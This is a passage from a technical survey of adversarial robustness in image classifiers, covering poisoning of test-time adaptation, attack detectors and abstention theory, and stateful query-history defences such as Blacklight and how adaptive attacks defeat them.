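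The main weakness is in batch normalisation, which rescales each of the network's internal signals using its average and spread over the batch. Suppose a signal averages 3 over a batch of 200 images, and an honest user's image gives 5, which is 2 above the average. If an attacker replaces ten of the other images with ones that give 43, the average rises to about 5 and the honest user's image no longer stands out. An attacker who shifts many signals this way can change the model's answer for that image.

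Wu and colleagues attacked six methods that change the model during deployment, using ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. Against every method, putting ten malicious images in a batch of 200 made the model give another user's image a wrong class of the attacker's choice in more than 92% of trials. On a similarly damaged version of CIFAR-10, ten images succeeded only about a quarter of the time, and the attacker needed 40 to succeed in more than 80% of trials. Mixing in averages from training and starting from an adversarially trained model both made the attack harder. Together with other adjustments, these measures cut the success rate on ImageNet by 40 to 50 percentage points with little loss of accuracy, but an attacker could still succeed by using more malicious images.

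Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the current model and can see everyone else's images in the batch. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) drops these assumptions and uses substitute models to build the malicious images. It also finds four common adaptation methods generally vulnerable. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024), Su, Li and colleagues object that the attacker in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks* sends all the malicious images before anyone else uses the system. Their own attacker knows only the original model, cannot see other users' images and has to share the stream of queries with those users.

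Under these conditions, the result depended heavily on the method. Su and colleagues used damaged CIFAR-10 images, of which the original model misclassified about 44% without updates. TENT, which minimises entropy much as DENT does, reduced the error rate to 20%, but the attack raised it to 74%, which is worse than making no updates. Two more cautious methods, CoTTA and ROID, stayed at or below 21% under every attack tested. DENT's reset would stop the attack's effects from accumulating across batches, but images within a batch can still affect one another.

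Su and colleagues found several practices that seemed to help: ignoring inputs on which the model is unsure, averaging over altered copies of each image, changing the parameters slowly, and randomly restoring some of them to their original values. But slow changes and restored parameters keep the model close to a version the attacker may already know. Goodfellow wanted updates that attackers could neither predict nor exploit, and these practices may make the updates safer but more predictable.

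### When the attacker's knowledge is out of date

Goodfellow hoped that attackers would lose track of a changing model. Su and colleagues ran the closest test of this by comparing attackers with older and newer knowledge, although their attacks corrupt the model rather than fool it directly. The table gives the error rate on other people's images, averaged over three updating methods on damaged CIFAR-10 images. All three attackers used the same type of attack.

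| Model the attacker worked from | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 18.9 |
| Original model | 27.7 |
| Copy kept up to date through queries | 42.0 |
| Live model | 45.5 |

Working from the original model made the attack much weaker. But the attacker could recover about 80% of the difference by training a copy to match the probabilities the live model returned for the attacker's own images. A service that returned only the chosen class would make this harder. An attacker with only the original model could also raise the error rate to 35.4% by switching to another type of attack.

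The evidence is weaker for attacks that fool the model directly. RMC's designers tested an attacker who knew the model from one input earlier but did not account for how RMC would learn from the next image. Chen and colleagues' attacker never saw the updated models but simulated this learning, and reduced RMC's accuracy to 8% when RMC used an ordinary network. Knowing how RMC learns was therefore enough to defeat it, even without knowing its current parameters.

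None of these experiments measures how quickly a copy of the model becomes less useful to an attacker. To measure this, researchers would give an attacker a full copy, let the deployed model change through ordinary use, and record how many attacks built on the copy still worked after ten, a hundred and a thousand updates. They would also have to let the attacker simulate the updates and refresh the copy through queries, since both methods worked well against the defences above.

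## Can a classifier refuse the inputs it would get wrong?

Most of the defences so far are designed to classify every input correctly. A classifier can also abstain, which helps when a refusal does less harm than a mistake. An airport gate that can't match a passenger's face to a passport, for example, can send the passenger to an officer.

### Deciding what to refuse

The simplest rule is a confidence threshold, where the classifier answers only if it gives its top class a probability of, say, at least 0.9. This catches many ordinary mistakes, but an attack that maximises the loss searches for confident mistakes. In the warm-up to their contest, Brown and colleagues tested a standard network that answered only 80% of the images. Its accuracy was 100% on clean images, but 1.6% under one attack and 4.0% under another.

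A defender can instead train a separate detector to tell attacked images from clean ones, using either the image or the classifier's internal signals. Another approach compares the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the image, on the theory that an attack depends on fine detail that the alteration destroys. Feature squeezing, an early example, reduces the number of colours or smooths the image, and refuses the input if the predictions differ too much. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, reports that a stronger attack later broke feature squeezing.

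In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's effect tends to grow suddenly at a few of the network's layers. At least one layer amplified the change beyond its normal range for 88% of attacked images, but for under 4% of harmlessly altered ones. Their detector therefore tries to reconstruct the signals in earlier layers from those in the last one, and treats large errors as a sign of attack. It also alters the image slightly and checks whether the answer changes more than expected from the internal signals.

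Evaluations of any such detector should report two error rates together, how often the system accepts an input and gets it wrong and how often it refuses a legitimate input. A detector can bring the first rate to zero by refusing every input, or the second by refusing none. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) points out that the designers of a prominent 2018 detector had tested it only on adversarial examples, so their test could not reveal false alarms.

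False alarms matter because attacks are usually rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but refuses 5% of honest inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it stops 95 attacks and refuses 4,995 honest inputs, about 53 for each attack it catches.

### Ten detectors in 2017, four more in 2021

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker used a strong attack without knowing that a detector existed. Against an attacker who knew everything about the defense, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images that got past the detectors looked the same as the originals.

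One of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner tested adds an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a ten-class digit classifier and trains the network to put attacked images there. It caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the new network directly, they succeeded every time, and the changes they had to make to the images were on average only 10% larger than for the original network. On CIFAR-10, the method caught 70% of attacks by attackers who didn't know about it, but it also rejected 40% of clean images.

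Another detector was a separate network. To attack it and the classifier together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one eleven-class classifier, in which the score for "adversarial" was

$$(Z_D+1)\cdot\max_i Z_i .$$

Here $Z_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$, and $Z_D$ is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags an input as adversarial. If the top class scores 12, "adversarial" scores 18 when $Z_D$ is 0.5 and becomes the prediction, but it scores only 6 when $Z_D$ is −0.5, so the top class is predicted instead. An ordinary attack aimed at one of the other ten classes therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector, and this attack always succeeded. Carlini and Wagner warn that a more obvious choice of loss often makes a detector look much stronger than it is.

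An attacker must fool the classifier and avoid the detector, and these goals can conflict. The usual attack minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses. If the weight is badly chosen, the attack uses up its budget making an image look normal to the detector while the classifier still labels it correctly. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) avoids the weight by working on one goal at a time. Each step tries to fool the classifier if it is still right, and otherwise tries to make the detector less likely to flag the image.

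They also remove from each step the part that would affect the other goal. Suppose that brightening two pixels equally helps fool the classifier, and that the detector responds only to the left pixel and is less likely to flag the input when that pixel is darker. The attack then brightens only the right pixel, which makes progress against the classifier without affecting the detector.

This attack reduced four detectors from leading conferences to 0% accuracy. One of them, the honeypot defence, plants a weakness in the network during training that attacks will find, leaving a recognisable trace. Its designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. At the same perturbation budget, Bryniarski and colleagues succeeded on every image when the detector refused 5% of clean images, and on 93% when it refused half of them. Against a crude one-step attack, the same detector had ranked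 attacked images as more suspicious than clean ones 99.4% of the time.

Researchers who propose detectors now often test them against adaptive attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026), for instance, uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector jointly. Yun and colleagues also study adaptive attacks, but their main claim of strong detection covers only standard attacks. They observed the pattern of sudden shifts in the attacks they measured, and an attacker who knows about it can search for images that avoid it.

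### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, though a very slow one that withstands changes only half as large as those the detector can handle. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector has to notice only that something is wrong with an image, without working out what it originally showed.

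Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system $f$ that returns either a class or a refusal, written $\bot$. Its error rate under attack is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\ne y\ \text{ or }\ f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and $d$ measures the size of the change. The system succeeds on an image $x$ if it classifies the clean version correctly and either correctly classifies or refuses every altered version $\hat x$ within the budget $\epsilon$. Refusing a clean image counts as an error, so a system can't succeed by refusing everything.

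The slow classifier works as follows on an image that an attacker may have changed by up to $\epsilon/2$:

1. Run the detector system, and if it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it refuses, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of the input for one that it accepts.
3. Return the class that it gives to that image, or guess if there is none.

Take a single red value of 100 and a detector that is robust to changes of up to 8. The attacker may move the value by up to 4 and chooses 104, which the detector refuses. The classifier then searches the values within 4 of 104, from 100 to 108. It is sure to find an accepted value, because the detector accepts the original 100. It may find another first, such as 107, but that label will also be correct, because every value in the range is within 8 of the original and the detector must either refuse it or classify it correctly. Engineers use the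 same argument for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

This gives a quick way to check claims about detectors. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, there must be a slow classifier with 90% at 4/255. The best real classifier in 2021 had about 79% at 4/255 without extra training data. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. The table shows some of the claims for CIFAR-10. Where a paper gave separate error rates, Tramèr added up the false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary mistakes, which if anything understates the claim.

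| Budget for the detector | Claimed accuracy with refusals (%) | Best classifier at half the budget, 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 per value | 96 | 85 |
| 8/255 per value | 66 | 79 |
| 20/255 per value | 81 | 59 |
| 26/255 per value | 80 | 44 |
| 2.9 in total ($\ell_2$) | 75 | 30 |
| 4.0 in total ($\ell_2$) | 56 | 10 |

The claim at 8/255 is unremarkable, but those at 20/255 and 26/255 would still be extraordinary now because they imply about 80% accuracy at 10/255 and 13/255. The top network on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy at only 8/255. On handwritten digits, one team claimed 74% accuracy for its detector under changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the 14 papers included no adaptive attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

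### What the slowness leaves open

The search in step 2 is computationally infeasible. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has nine permitted settings, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images to check. The proof therefore does not rule out a fast, robust detector for a task that has no fast, robust classifier.

Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be a surprise, because nobody knew how to turn extra computation into robustness. The evidence at the time suggested that classifiers lacked data, not computing power. For example, adversarial training reached 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and failed only on new ones. This argument is a reason to doubt that a claimed detector works, but disproving the claim still takes an attack.

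Newer theory somewhat weakens the premise. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compared detecting an attack with mitigating it, which means giving a correct output anyway. They proved that in classification, detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, they also constructed a generative task where mitigation is possible but detection is not. Intuitively, a defender who can recover the right class can check it against the original answer, whereas two different generated texts may both be correct.

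The October 2026 revision, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), proves that a defence that computes more after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. This formally supports the idea of a test-time defence, though the proof again relies on cryptographic assumptions and comes from work on generative tasks. It does not show that extra computation would help an image classifier.

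Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector refuses an image whenever some other image within $\epsilon/2$ of it would get a different class, so it also refuses clean images that lie near a boundary between classes. A detector built from Bartoldson and colleagues' network would withstand changes of up to 16/255, but accuracy on clean images would fall from 93.68% to at most 73.71%.

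Results from certified defences show roughly how much a classifier gains from being able to refuse inputs. The best certified classifier that Tramèr lists for CIFAR-10 had 39% accuracy against changes of up to 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A fast certified detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. With the option to refuse, defenders could therefore withstand changes about twice as large at nearly the same accuracy.

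### Refusing after seeing the whole batch

All these results concern small changes to a clean image. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the attacker to send any input, including the same misclassified input over and over. It shows that a classifier can still make few errors if it may refuse inputs and sees a whole unlabeled batch before deciding which to refuse.

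The classifier needs to be able to refuse because the training examples may give no information about an input unlike any of them. A simple example shows why it also needs to see the whole batch of test inputs. Suppose the inputs are numbers, the true rule is "positive inside one interval, negative outside it", and all the training examples happen to be negative. The interval could lie in any gap between them. If the classifier must decide on each number alone, it has to refuse every gap or risk unlimited errors in one. If it can see the whole batch, it can refuse only the gaps that contain more than, say, ten of the batch's numbers and answer "negative" elsewhere. It then makes at most ten errors, because the interval fits inside a single gap.

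Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this to other sets of possible rules:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Receive the batch, and look for another rule that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees with it on as much of the batch as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, refuse every input on which they disagree, and look for another such rule among the inputs that remain.
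4. Otherwise stop, and classify what remains.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the classifier were still wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch after the algorithm stopped. The true rule agrees with the classifier on the training examples and disagrees with it on all those mistakes, so the algorithm would have found a large disagreement and continued. The algorithm refuses few inputs from honest users, because it never refuses a training example and their new inputs come from the same source as the training examples.

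With $n$ training examples and a batch of $n$ inputs, both the share of wrong answers in the batch and the share of honest inputs refused are at most

$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta},$$

except with probability $\delta$. The number $d$, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of rules is: it is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For $d=10$ and a million examples of each kind, $\epsilon^*$ is about 2%. If an attacker repeats one mistake until it fills more than 2% of the batch, the classifier refuses every copy. This holds even if the attacker knows the classifier, the training data and the algorithm.

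That directly answers the test set attack, and it fits Goodfellow's argument, because the classifier decides afresh for each batch which inputs to refuse. But the guarantee is far out of reach for neural networks. If $d$ is a million, which is modest for a network, keeping both errors to 2% requires about 190 billion training examples and as many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. The guarantee also assumes that some rule in the set is always right. If the best rule errs on 1% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that both errors stay below about 3.5%.

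One experiment tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. The attacker found one misclassified example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 near-copies of each by slightly changing one pixel. These near-copies made up half of the test batch. A second classifier, trained to distinguish the training letters from those in the batch, picked out most of the near-copies while refusing few of the other letters. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides what to refuse without seeing the batch, handled unfamiliar capital letters well but failed on the near-copies. The experiment illustrates the idea but is not a demanding test of it, because the attacker did not try to disguise the repetition and the simplified version lacks the theorem's guarantee.

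Many systems have to classify each input immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that these systems could still benefit from later checks, such as a site reviewing each day's uploads overnight and removing images it had wrongly allowed. This might limit the spread of a fake image, but it would not help a system that controls entry to a building, because an intruder would already have been let in.

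### When inputs arrive one at a time

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), Goel, Hanneke and colleagues study a classifier that must answer or refuse each input before seeing the next. Legitimate inputs come from a fixed distribution, and an attacker may insert others at any point. The classifier learns the true label after each response. Wrong answers and refusals of legitimate inputs count against it, but refusals of the attacker's inputs do not.

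If the attacker controlled the whole stream and every refusal counted, even a rule as simple as an interval would be impossible to learn. Goel and colleagues proved that free refusals on the attacker's inputs remove this obstacle, provided the distribution of honest inputs is known. Their method measures how much uncertainty remains about the true rule. The classifier answers only if one of the two possible labels would reduce that uncertainty sharply, and it then predicts the other label. Each mistake therefore reduces the uncertainty sharply, so the classifier can't be wrong very often.

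Real defenders rarely know the distribution of honest inputs. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies what is possible without that knowledge, using a version of the method where the classifier refuses if neither label would cut the uncertainty by more than a tenth. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, studies the case where no available rule fits every label. This work is mathematics about idealised learners, and it assumes that true labels keep arriving, which is a strong assumption for a deployed image classifier.

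### The contest that never got past its warm-up

The bird-or-bicycle contest would have tested abstention against attackers who could send any unambiguous image. Brown and colleagues planned to split the prize money equally between the winning defence and the attackers. They also planned to publish the attack images every week and require each new defence to withstand all the earlier images.

Brown and colleagues wanted someone to beat three fixed attacks before they opened the contest: small changes to pixel values, shifts and rotations, and a search that starts from a badly altered image. The 2019 entry that did so is called LLR_ADV_TRAIN, a name that suggests adversarial training rather than a new way to abstain. They had expected many "uninteresting defenses" to pass this stage by fitting the known attacks. The full contest was still in preparation, so it produced no evidence on whether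 abstention can stop an unrestricted attacker.

The rules give little credit for a defence against correlated attacks, because a model that changes only after its first confident mistake has already lost. Goodfellow nevertheless expected the winner to need such a defence.

### Asking a person for the label

If people labelled the suspicious inputs, as Goodfellow proposed, a system could correct a mistake as well as stop repeating it. The amount of labelling depends on how many legitimate inputs the system refuses. A service that receives a million images a day and refuses 5% of the legitimate ones would need about 50,000 labels a day. At five seconds each, that is full-time work for about nine people, and an attacker could add to it by sending suspicious images. Brown and colleagues planned to limit each team to ten attack images a day because people had to judge every one. Sometimes labelling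 is not allowed. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a messaging platform that trains its classifier on public messages but is not allowed to let staff read private ones.

People would also see only the inputs that the system flagged. They would never see an image that the classifier got wrong with high confidence and the detector accepted. The sequential theory avoids this problem by assuming that every true label eventually arrives, whether or not the classifier requested it.

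Song and colleagues' system for cars can request a label from the driver, but they tested it only with attacks meant to fool its models. A proper test would also let the attacker target the requests, either by flooding reviewers with them or by sending borderline images that reviewers are likely to mislabel. It would measure how many errors the attacker causes per label requested.

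## Can a record of past queries reveal an attack?

Stateful defences compare each new query with stored ones, so they can refuse an image that a detector examining each input alone would accept. Goodfellow's memorising classifier, the simplest case, refuses only exact repeats. The defences below also refuse near copies, because an attacker who can only send images and read the answers usually needs hundreds or thousands of similar queries to build one adversarial image.

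### Why an attacker's queries look alike

A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient, so they estimate it by changing the image slightly and seeing how the answer changes. Testing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values separately would take thousands of queries for a single step, so many attacks change all the values at random and average the results. If the service returns only the chosen class, most small changes leave the answer the same, and the attacker needs even more samples. After each small step, the attacker samples again around the new image.

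Some attacks start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and gradually make it more like the image the attacker wants misclassified, keeping it just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) ran one attack of this kind and one that estimates the classifier's gradient on CIFAR-10, letting the attacker see only the predicted class. The boundary attack needed an average of 14,720 queries per adversarial image, and the gradient attack needed 325,200. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that successive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of benign images.

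### One store per account, or one for everyone

A stateful defence adds five parts to a classifier: a feature extractor that reduces each image to a short description, a query store that keeps the descriptions, a measure of similarity between a new query and the stored ones, a similarity threshold, and an action the defence takes when a query crosses that threshold. The table compares Chen, Carlini and Wagner's design with Blacklight.

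| Part | 2019 design | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | Neural network that gives similar pictures similar descriptions | Hashes of short runs of colour values |
| Query store | One per account | One for all users, emptied daily |
| Similarity measure | Average distance to the 50 closest stored queries | Number of hashes shared with the closest stored query |
| Threshold | Set to flag 0.1% of the training images | More than 25 of 50 hashes |
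| Action | Close the account | Refuse the query |

The 2019 design compares pictures with a neural network because a slight rotation changes most pixel values and would defeat a direct pixel comparison. Chen, Carlini and Wagner measured security by the number of accounts an attacker would lose. Their most effective attack used a trained network to disguise its queries. It succeeded on 76% of images, and the attacker lost 97 accounts per success, compared with 12 when the defence compared pixels directly.

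Blacklight uses hashes, which are codes that are easy to compute from data but practically impossible to turn back into it. It works as follows:

1. Sort the colour values into bins 50 steps wide, so that 110 and 115 count as the same.
2. Slide a window of 20 values along the image and compute a hash for each position, mixing in a secret number. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 hashes.
3. Sort the hashes and keep 50 from one end of the list.
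4. Refuse the image if any stored image shares more than 25 of them.

Moving one value into another bin changes at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, so the 50 that Blacklight keeps usually stay the same. The hashes are also quick to look up, so Blacklight can compare each query with past queries from all users.

Attackers can easily get extra accounts, which weakens the 2019 design. It cannot raise an alarm until an account has sent about 50 queries, and it clears its store of past queries after each alarm, so an attacker who keeps switching accounts can send about 50 queries from each without raising an alarm. When Li, Shan and colleagues tested the 2019 design, it flagged fewer than 2% of attack queries, and attackers who persisted succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Blacklight flagged between 69% and nearly 100% of the queries, depending on the attack, and no attack succeeded within 100,000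 queries. Switching accounts does not help against Blacklight because all accounts share one store. Blacklight also refuses queries instead of closing accounts, which does less harm if the user turns out to be honest.

An attacker can wait for Blacklight to empty its store of past queries, but the fastest attack would then take about three years, because each day allows only about one query before the next refusal.

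### What a refusal tells the attacker

An attacker can also learn about the threshold from refusals. Comparing a query the defence accepts with one it refuses shows roughly how different queries have to be, and the attacker can adjust the attack accordingly. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used this against three defences that refuse queries: Blacklight; PIHA, which hashes the texture of blocks of an image; and IIoT-SDA, which protects a malware detector for industrial devices. The attacker did not know which defence was in place, or whether there was one.

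The table shows the success rate of the best of six attacks, before and after Feng and colleagues adapted them. They ran each attack on 100 inputs.

| Defence and task | Best standard attack (%) | Best adapted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 99 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0 | 100 |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 29 | 99 |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 28 | 100 |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | 91 | 100 |

The rise in attack success from zero to nearly 100% was against Blacklight, the strongest of the three defences. One existing attack already beat IIoT-SDA 91% of the time. The defences also added little to the cost of an attack. On CIFAR-10, one attack took about 1,540 queries against Blacklight and about 900 against an undefended classifier, a difference of less than a dollar at $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries. The largest extra cost was about $18, for an attack on ImageNet that aimed for a particular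 wrong class and could see only the class the classifier chose.

Feng and colleagues used only newer attacks and a few accounts against the 2019 design. One attack needed 67 queries and two accounts, and another 146 queries and three accounts. In both, any wrong answer counted as success. Attacks that had to produce a particular wrong class used 18 to 21 accounts, far fewer than the 2019 figure of 97.

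Chen, Carlini and Wagner anticipated that closing an account would reveal something about the threshold. They estimated that an attacker would learn roughly six bits of information per account, and so would need thousands of accounts to learn enough. If a defence only refuses queries, the attacker can keep using the same account. The defender therefore has to choose between closing accounts, which deters only attackers who find accounts expensive, and refusing queries, which lets the attacker learn about the threshold almost for free.

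If the defence hides refusals by returning random labels, someone who isn't attacking may get a wrong answer just by sending the same image twice. Feng and colleagues also tested Blacklight combined with PIHA, and their best attack still succeeded 95% of the time. Their results on text are less complete. Blacklight reduced the success rate of a word-substitution attack on film reviews from 100% to 0%. An adapted version of the attack succeeded 78% of the time, but it changed a fifth of the words on average.

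### Catching attacks without refusing honest users

A defender can respond to a more careful attacker by setting a stricter threshold, but this also refuses more honest queries. When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter, its false-alarm rate on about a million small images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and all six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time. At those rates, a service that receives a million honest queries a day would refuse 9,000 of them instead of 2,000.

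Those images were mostly unrelated to one another, but some honest users constantly send near copies. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, sent every frame of 100 videos of people's faces as a separate query. Blacklight refused 31.68% of the frames and PIHA refused 23.66%, so a service that analyses video could hardly use either.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tried to find out how good the balance could be. Let $\alpha_{\text{det}}$ be the share of attack queries that the defence catches and $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$ the share of honest queries that it refuses. Their bound amounts to

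$$\alpha_{\text{det}}\;\le\;\Pr\left(\|\delta\|\le\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{\text{fp}}}\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the random change that the attacker adds to the image, and $M$ is the average distance between two honest images. The ratio $K_U/K_L$ is 1 if the feature extractor stretches all distances equally and larger if it stretches some more than others. The threshold cannot be much larger than the typical distance between honest images without causing many false alarms, so an attacker can escape detection by keeping queries further apart than the threshold.

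The bound shows which quantities matter, but it is a poor guide to real detection rates. Raising the allowed false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% increases the right-hand side of the bound by less than 1%. Standard attack queries are also much closer together than honest images, so the bound allows nearly perfect detection of them.

Hooda and colleagues' measurements are more informative. They tested Blacklight and PIHA on samples of a million images and found that catching more attack queries always meant refusing more legitimate ones. This trade-off got worse as the attacker's random changes grew. On ImageNet, both defences performed poorly once those changes typically exceeded about 1% of the colour range.

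### Looking at the whole sequence

Blacklight checks only whether a new query is too close to one earlier query. An attacker can keep every pair of queries just far enough apart to avoid detection, but a long attack still leaves a large group of loosely related images. Li, Zhang and colleagues look for such groups. Their defence links each new query to the most similar stored one, unless the two are too different, and adds up the similarities along the links in each group. If 500 attack queries each share 20% of their features with the nearest earlier one, the total is about 100, while two identical legitimate images give a total of 1. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals, and a small neural network then checks their shape.

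In Li, Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the adapted attacks from Feng and colleagues succeeded 4.08% of the time on average, and the defence refused only 0.23% of the video frames. The attacks did best on CIFAR-10, where two of them reached 18% and 20%. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks sometimes finished within ten queries, before the queries had formed a recognisable group.

In their comparison with older defences, all 36 success rates for Blacklight and PIHA on the three datasets shared with Feng and colleagues exactly match the earlier paper's figures, so they were probably taken from it rather than measured again. They tested the new defence with attacks that Feng and colleagues had designed to avoid sending any query too close to a single earlier one. A harder test would use an attack that tries to keep the whole group's score low.

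A malware detector typically records whether a program has each of a long list of features, such as a call to a particular system function, so an attacker cannot change a feature by a tiny amount. Attackers instead add features copied from harmless programs, and often need 100 queries or fewer. In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested the 2019 design on malware and found that it did poorly. Against an attacker with access to the training data, it let through between 37.5% and 69.9% of attacks on average, depending on the dataset.

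MalProtect combines several warning signs, including how similar the queries are, which features they share and how unusual they look. Against it, the same attacker succeeded on average between 5% and 13% of the time. The most influential sign came from a network trained to reconstruct normal programs, which reconstructs unusual ones poorly. Much of the protection may therefore come from detecting unusual inputs rather than from comparing queries, and attackers have repeatedly beaten such detectors in image recognition.

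Rashid and Such also tried an attacker who knew exactly how MalProtect worked. That attacker removed features as well as adding them, to make the queries look more ordinary, but did no better. In some cases the attack became less successful as it removed more features, which suggests that a stronger attack is possible.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use the classifier's confidence to distinguish attacks from harmless queries that are nearly identical. Their defence collects similar queries, then checks whether confidence in the first image's class follows a pattern over time. During an attack, that confidence tends to drift because each query builds on earlier answers. In a series of stills from a security camera, it should vary without a trend, though a slow change such as nightfall might produce one.

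The defence flagged all 100 attack sequences on each of two datasets and none of the 300 harmless ones. With its usual settings, Blacklight also caught every attack, but it flagged 96% to 100% of the harmless series of camera stills. With settings chosen to avoid those false alarms, it caught only 53% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41% on ImageNet.

The evidence that the defence works against an attacker who adapts is much weaker. Lee and colleagues ran two of Feng and colleagues' adapted attacks against only the first stage of the defence, and both failed. Both also failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for them. Since the attacks failed even against a defence already known to be vulnerable, their failure against the new one is little evidence that it is robust.

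### Limiting queries and making some cost more

Goodfellow's proposed cap on each user's queries applies no matter how much the queries differ, but it has to be low. In 2019, Google's image-recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, enough to complete the 1,540-query attack on Blacklight in under a minute. A cap of 100 queries a day would make that attack take 16 days, but an attacker with 16 accounts could still finish it in one day. That cap would also prevent many legitimate uses, such as sorting a photo collection.

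Charging for queries adds little protection unless the defence forces the attacker to waste many of them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimated that an attacker restricted to one account would pay about $1,500 to avoid detection by a defence that stores the last 10,000 queries, compared with $20 to attack an undefended service. That estimate depended on the attacks available in 2019. Newer attacks need far fewer queries, and an attacker with several accounts avoids most of the waste.

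Debenedetti and colleagues have pointed out that queries flagged as harmful are worse for an attacker than other queries. On a site that filters prohibited images, an accepted upload has almost no consequences for the attacker, while a flagged one may lead to a ban. Suppose the site closes an account after one flagged upload. An attack that sends 1,000 queries and has half of them flagged uses up 500 accounts, while one that sends 5,000 and has 50 flagged uses up only 50. The total number of queries can therefore be a poor measure of the resources an attack needs.

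Attacks that follow the decision boundary are vulnerable to this defense because their queries keep getting both answers. The site also needs no similarity measure, since it can use the classifier's own answers to detect an attack. But closing an account after a single flagged image would hurt honest users. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate images, someone who uploads 100 of them has a 63% chance of losing the account. The approach also can't protect a classifier whose answers are all innocent, such as one that names animals.

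### Attacks prepared offline

A record of past queries cannot reveal an attack that the attacker prepared on a private copy of the model or on a similar model. The defender sees only the finished image, which resembles none of the recorded queries.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend combining their defence with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial images built against several other networks. In their CIFAR-10 tests, this cut the success rate of one strong attack, using images transferred from another network, from 59.1% to 16.4%. But the error rate on clean images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%, so the test set attack would need about seven queries instead of 13. Those queries would not raise an alarm, because they are ordinary images with little in common.

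Once an attacker has found an input that the classifier gets wrong, a shared store of past queries can at least block further copies of it, including the slightly altered ones that Goodfellow's memorising classifier would accept. It doesn't help if the attacker sends many unrelated misclassified inputs once each.

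## What must an evaluation show before a robustness claim is believed?

Calling a classifier robust means claiming that no attack within the threat model works. Evaluators cannot try every attack, so they can only report that the ones they tried failed. Those attacks may have failed because the classifier makes no mistakes within the perturbation budget, or because the attacks did not find the mistakes it makes.

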